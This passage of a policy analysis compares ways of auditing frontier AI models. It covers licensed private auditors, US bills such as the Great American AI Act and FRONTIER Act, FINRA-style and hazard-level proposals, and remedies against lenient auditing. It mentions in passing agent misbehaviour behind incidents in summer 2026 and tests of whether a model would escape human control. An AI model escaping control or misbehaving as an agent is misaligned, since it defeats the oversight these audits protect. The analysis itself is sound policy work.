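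Developers may still come to see the institute as the regulator's agent. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow, so it already has this problem without a separate regulator. Publishing a list of the findings the institute must pass to the regulator would at least let companies know what to expect.

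## Could licensed private auditors do the testing under state supervision?

A regulator that can't hire enough testers could leave testing to private auditors and supervise them. American proposals call these auditors independent verification organisations, meaning private or non-profit bodies that the state licenses to check developers' safety claims. A developer has to hire one to test and report. The regulator needs fewer testers of its own than the UK institute does, but its officials still have to be able to recognise a bad audit.

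American companies are already hiring auditors without a licensing system. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place outside evaluators inside their companies, with access much like an employee's. On 3 December, under a non-binding accord, AI company leaders and the chairs of the White House's AI task force set an end-of-month deadline for hiring external safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

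### From licence to report

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how a licensing system might work. Its authors work for organisations that promote or carry out AI evaluation, so they have an interest in the field's growth, but they openly acknowledge that much of the system does not exist yet.

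Each auditor's licence would cover particular kinds of work. An organisation that knew how to test AI tutors in classrooms would not automatically be allowed to test a model's cyber abilities. Before each audit, the auditor would write down which version of the model it would examine, what question it would answer and what evidence it needed. The evidence could include training data, internal test results and interviews with staff. If the company refused a request for evidence, a neutral arbitrator would settle the dispute.

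An auditor could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company could not pass by withholding records. METR had no such protection when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 largely from figures that Anthropic supplied.

The company and the licensing body would receive the full report, and the public would get a statement of what the auditor tested, what it found and what it could not check. Each finding would apply only to the version tested. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, so a developer audited twice a year would release about three models between audits. A half-yearly audit can check whether a company follows its safety procedures, but it is poorly suited to checking each model.

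Several American states have built parts of this system. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets auditors earn a state designation, but no developer has to use them. Illinois requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, but its law doesn't name a body to license the auditors.

Connecticut will approve up to five auditors in a pilot, and a company that passes an audit can use the result to support its defence in a civil case. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but it also makes lenient auditors more attractive because a pass is worth money.

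### The Great American AI Act

The main federal plan is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft would have the US center license organisations to audit frontier models for catastrophic risks twice a year, and oversee their work. The center would leave NIST but stay in the Commerce Department.

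The draft would authorise $100 million for the center, ten times its current appropriation and slightly more than the UK institute's budget. That would pay for supervision and the center's other work. Developers would hire the auditors themselves.

Transformer reported that a developer would have to have a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. If an auditor advised waiting in a case like the vulnerable water companies, the developer could still release the model the next day. A court might later ask why the developer had ignored a written warning, but that gives the developer a reason to fix the fault only if it expects someone to sue.

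The draft would also let people sue auditors only for wilful misconduct, as Kalkar and colleagues note. A fair argument for this is that a non-profit with thirty staff could not pay for the damage from an attack on a power grid, and probably could not insure against it. Without protection, only very large firms might apply for licences. But a careless auditor would then risk little beyond losing its licence. The US center would have to be good at spotting carelessness, because nobody could sue over it.

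The draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and most Democrats found that provision too broad. Transformer reports that this all but ended the draft's chances in the current Congress, and its sponsors turned to passing parts of it separately.

The audit requirement is in the FRONTIER Act, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July with Trahan among the cosponsors, and its requirements increase with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The largest developers would need an audit every six months from an organisation licensed through the Commerce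 Department.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan has since revised the bill and that Obernolte had not formally joined the new version by 4 December. The revision goes much further than the June draft. A new regulator in the Commerce Department could block dangerous models, and stronger state laws would remain in force. But the bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator could have the power to stop a release without an agreed test for when to use it.

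Two rival proposals appeared at about the same time. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on private auditors but would require government approval before each release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, was the only bipartisan proposal of these. It would put government evaluators inside the companies instead, and most of it would not take effect for 18 months. Little of this Congress remains, so the sponsors of all these plans will almost certainly have to start again.

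### Who tests, and who can stop a release?

Other American proposals from 2026 give private auditors a smaller role or none. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US securities brokers. The industry funds FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

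OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law on 2 June. Khan (2026) examines it clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. An unsigned November proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, would have the government sort models into hazard levels, much as it already sorts nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

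| | Great American AI Act | FINRA-style body | OpenAI's blueprint | Hazard-level framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Licensed private auditors | A body that the industry funds | The US center tests models, and private auditors check company procedures | Federal examiners based inside the companies |
| When | Twice a year | Up to 30 days before release | Before release, with a yearly audit | While developers build the model |
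| Power over release | Developers may ignore the auditor's advice | Voluntary at first, then a condition of US release | None, and developers can release if the center misses its deadline | Safeguards must match the hazard level |

The Council on Foreign Relations article, by former technical officials of the NSA and NIST and a third specialist, is fairly sympathetic to the FINRA model but raises concerns about who pays. FINRA requires public members of its board to outnumber industry members, but that may not be enough because public members can have industry interests of their own. The article recommends that developers pay for shared testing tools but that no company money go towards defining what "safe" means. This division is sensible because other engineers can inspect a faulty tool, whereas a weak definition of safety would weaken every test that relied on it.

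A body with early access to every developer's models would also be an obvious target for spies, more so than FINRA has been. Foreign governments may be reluctant to accept its verdicts because American companies would fund it.

OpenAI's blueprint keeps the most important tests in public hands, but the center could not block a release, and a developer would not have to wait if the center ran late. Khan points out that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as the center's staffing. The private audits would mostly check whether a developer followed its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it. OpenAI does accept that developers should be liable for severe harms without a blanket exemption, though the blueprint leaves the details to Congress.

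Eight days later, Anthropic instead proposed tests like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse a release. But Kalkar and colleagues recount that by October Anthropic was circulating a draft bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, one that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A regulator would find it hard to show from a test result that such a disaster was imminent.

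The hazard-level framework would give examiners the most access, letting them see a company's facilities and models during development. They might therefore have noticed the kind of agent behaviour that caused the incidents of summer 2026. But the framework does not specify whether an examiner could stop a release. Its liability rules apply to AI for high-risk military and intelligence work, and could require a company that knowingly hid a serious risk to pay for the harm.

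It also gives NIST, the energy laboratories and several security and health agencies only six months to publish the levels. The US center's guide to benchmarks, a much simpler document, was still a draft ten months after it was first published.

### Which tests should the state keep?

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) addresses this question by comparing nine existing inspection systems, mostly American. The systems include safety certification for aircraft, cybersecurity at nuclear power plants, approval of medical software, authorisation of radio devices and audits of company accounts.

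In each case, the researchers asked who designs the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it. In aviation, public bodies do much of all three. For radio devices, private laboratories collect and judge the evidence, and the government assesses the laboratories.

Public bodies tended to be heavily involved where outsiders could be seriously harmed, the risks were poorly understood, a company's claims were costly to check, and the information was sensitive. The researchers call this combination "criticality". Where criticality is low and there are many products to check, they think private auditors make more sense because they can expand faster. They would let a company choose its own auditor only if the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised.

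For AI, this reasoning implies that the state, or experts it appoints, should run tests that need access to a model's internal workings or to secrets about weapons. Under public supervision, private firms could check a company's management and security and run simpler tests that use only the model's inputs and outputs. The Great American AI Act would have licensed auditors assess catastrophic risks, which includes much of the work that Stein and colleagues would keep in public hands.

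Their evidence shows how governments have divided the work, but they did not measure whether the public inspectors did it better. Nuclear and aviation regulators may also employ many inspectors partly because past disasters made voters demand them. Still, the criteria are reasonable, and testing whether a model will escape human control meets nearly all of them.

Khan argues that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private auditing industry from nothing. But if each developer released a model every two months, there would be 30 models a year to test, and the UK institute took two years to study a little more than 30 systems.

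Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for AI audits, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences. They call this a rough first estimate, and it assumes that the risks stay high. The US center has far fewer employees, and the UK institute has only about 100 technical staff. Private auditors could reduce the number needed, but the government would still have to staff the most sensitive tests.

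### Do auditors go easy on the companies that pay them?

Critics of private auditing most often cite the credit-rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors trusted the ratings. An AI developer that picks its own auditor could shop around in the same way, and the auditor would know that it might lose the next contract if its report was harsh.

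An auditor's conflict of interest can extend beyond the audit fee. In September Anthropic chose Accenture, a consultancy that also helps businesses adopt AI, to set up an evaluation practice. A firm may be reluctant to criticise a product that its other staff are helping customers to install. Kalkar and colleagues propose barring auditors from selling advice to the companies they audit, as American law partly does for accountants.

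Good evidence on the remedies comes from pollution control. Stein and colleagues cite a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues ran in the Indian state of Gujarat and published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat a sample of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less.

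This result is encouraging, but the researchers made all the changes at once, so it is unclear which remedy mattered most. Each remedy would also work somewhat differently for AI.

#### Assignment by the state

If a public body assigns the auditor, a developer cannot choose a lenient one. Assignment does less to prevent bias that comes from friendships and career hopes. Few people can test a frontier model, and many of them know the developers' staff, share their views about AI or hope to work with them. If there were only five developers and five auditors, they would soon know each other well, even if the auditors rotated often.

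Assignment also gives officials a way to punish a company. After its dispute with the White House, Anthropic might reasonably worry about which auditor such an administration would choose. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a committee whose members serve fixed terms choose among auditors' bids under published rules. A company could object to an auditor with a documented conflict of interest or a lack of expertise, but could not pick the replacement. A random draw among qualified auditors would be simpler and harder to abuse.

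#### Pooled fees

Under a pooled system, every developer pays a compulsory fee into a fund, and the fund pays the auditors. American drug companies already pay fees towards the government's review of their medicines, and public companies pay for the board that oversees their accountants. Kalkar and colleagues propose paying AI auditors as they complete agreed stages of work, regardless of the result. Auditors should not earn more for finding more faults, because that would give them a reason to exaggerate.

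The fee has to be compulsory. Meta set up a trust, with an initial $130 million over six years, to fund the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts. The trust legally separates the board from Meta, but the board still relies on Meta to add money. Even with a compulsory fee, a handful of AI developers would supply nearly the whole fund and could lobby together to shrink it, so a public body should set the amount.

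#### Random re-testing

Of these remedies, only re-testing can catch a lenient audit after it has happened. In a small market, though, officials have to repeat a large share of the audits. Suppose five auditors each do two audits a year and officials repeat one audit in five at random. An auditor who was lenient both times would have only a 36% chance of facing a re-test that year. If officials repeated half the audits, the chance would rise to 75%, and they would have to do only five re-tests a year, which a team the size of the UK institute could manage.

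The re-test would be harder to interpret than in Gujarat, where engineers could measure a chimney's emissions again. It has to use the same version of the model, with the same computing power and prompts, or a lenient auditor can explain away almost any difference between the two results.

Proposals differ on who should do the re-testing. Kalkar and colleagues want the licensing body to review a random sample of audits, the most important audits, and those that draw credible complaints. But they think it should not run evaluations itself, because that would create a conflict of interest, and they would send disputed findings to a panel of other licensed auditors. Stein and colleagues advise government institutes to carry out audits themselves to build expertise.

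For frontier models, the case for public testers is stronger. A panel of auditors would come from the same small group as the auditor under review, and its members might hesitate to embarrass someone who could later review them. The licensing body also has a conflict of interest, since a bad audit reflects badly on its decision to license the auditor. It could reduce this conflict by having a separate team choose and run the re-tests and publish how often their results differed from the audits. The US center could not do this on its present budget without giving up much of its own testing, so Congress would need to fund the re-tests before relying on the audits.
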